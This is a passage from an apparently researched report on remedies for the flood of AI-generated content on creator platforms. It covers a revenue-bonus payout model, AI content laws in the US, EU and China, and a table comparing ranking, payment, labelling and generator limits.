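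Suppose an AI picture earns $30 on average and costs nothing to make, and one in ten earns over $60. A handmade picture of the unusual breed earns $70 but takes $50 of work, leaving $20, so the creator prefers AI. If the platform adds $15 to everything that earns over $60, the handmade picture leaves her $35. An AI picture now brings an average of $31.50, because only one in ten gets the bonus, so she makes the picture by hand.

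Chaimanowong shows that, under certain conditions, this kind of rule is among the most profitable a platform could choose, because viewers engage more when they can find what they want. Some AI content always remains, and certain combinations of threshold and bonus leave the market without a stable outcome.

The result depends on each creator making at most one item. An operator who published a hundred AI pictures could expect to collect ten bonuses, or $150, without doing any of the work the bonus is meant to pay for. A platform could pay the bonus only once per creator, but then it would have to detect operators who use many accounts.

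Chaimanowong also assumes that AI users don't spend effort steering the generative model towards what sells, but real operators try out subjects, refine prompts and study their dashboards. Chaimanowong also treats revenue as a sign that viewers like something, so a video that earns its money by making people angry would qualify for the bonus as easily as one they enjoy.

### What the law covers

Most laws on AI content regulate what people may publish or must disclose, not how much a post earns. The US Take It Down Act, for example, makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. According to Gao and colleagues, China is the only country whose nationwide rules require labels on every kind of AI content, wherever people publish it online.

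The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative models to mark the models' output in a form that software can read. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of tools already on the market more time to add the marks.

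The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating reward. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from recommenders, and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its personalised recommender and features such as endless scrolling. If such a case forced a platform to change its ranking, it could change what is profitable to make. But the Act doesn't set rules for what payout programmes may pay for.

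### The remedies compared

The table includes the ranking changes and limits on generators discussed earlier. "Measured" means researchers counted what people made or posted, rather than what viewers saw or felt.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence | Side effects | Makers' behaviour measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank hostile posts lower for some viewers | Reach | Randomised trials by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues | Less time on some sites | No, makers kept their old reward |
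| Change the ranking for everyone | Reach | Studies of newspapers on Facebook by Garz and Szucs and by Shen | Makers may write for the new score | Yes, but not for AI content |
| Stop paying small channels | Pay | 2.8 fewer uploads a month in Abou El-Komboz and colleagues' study | Excludes small human creators | Yes, before generative video |
| Stop paying for copied or mass-produced posts | Pay | Statements by X and YouTube | Wrongly penalised creators, more AI rewriting | No |
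| Remove channels | Access to the platform | YouTube's removal of 16 channels, reported by Constantin | Operators may start again | No |
| Require AI labels | What viewers know | Experiments on sales and brands, and Wu and colleagues' model | Lower income for creators | No |
| Pay a bonus for items with high revenue | Pay | Chaimanowong's model | Bulk publishers could collect many bonuses | No |
| Block outputs in the generator | What a tool will make | AI Forensics' counts of Grok's images | Users can switch tools | Partly, through images posted on X |
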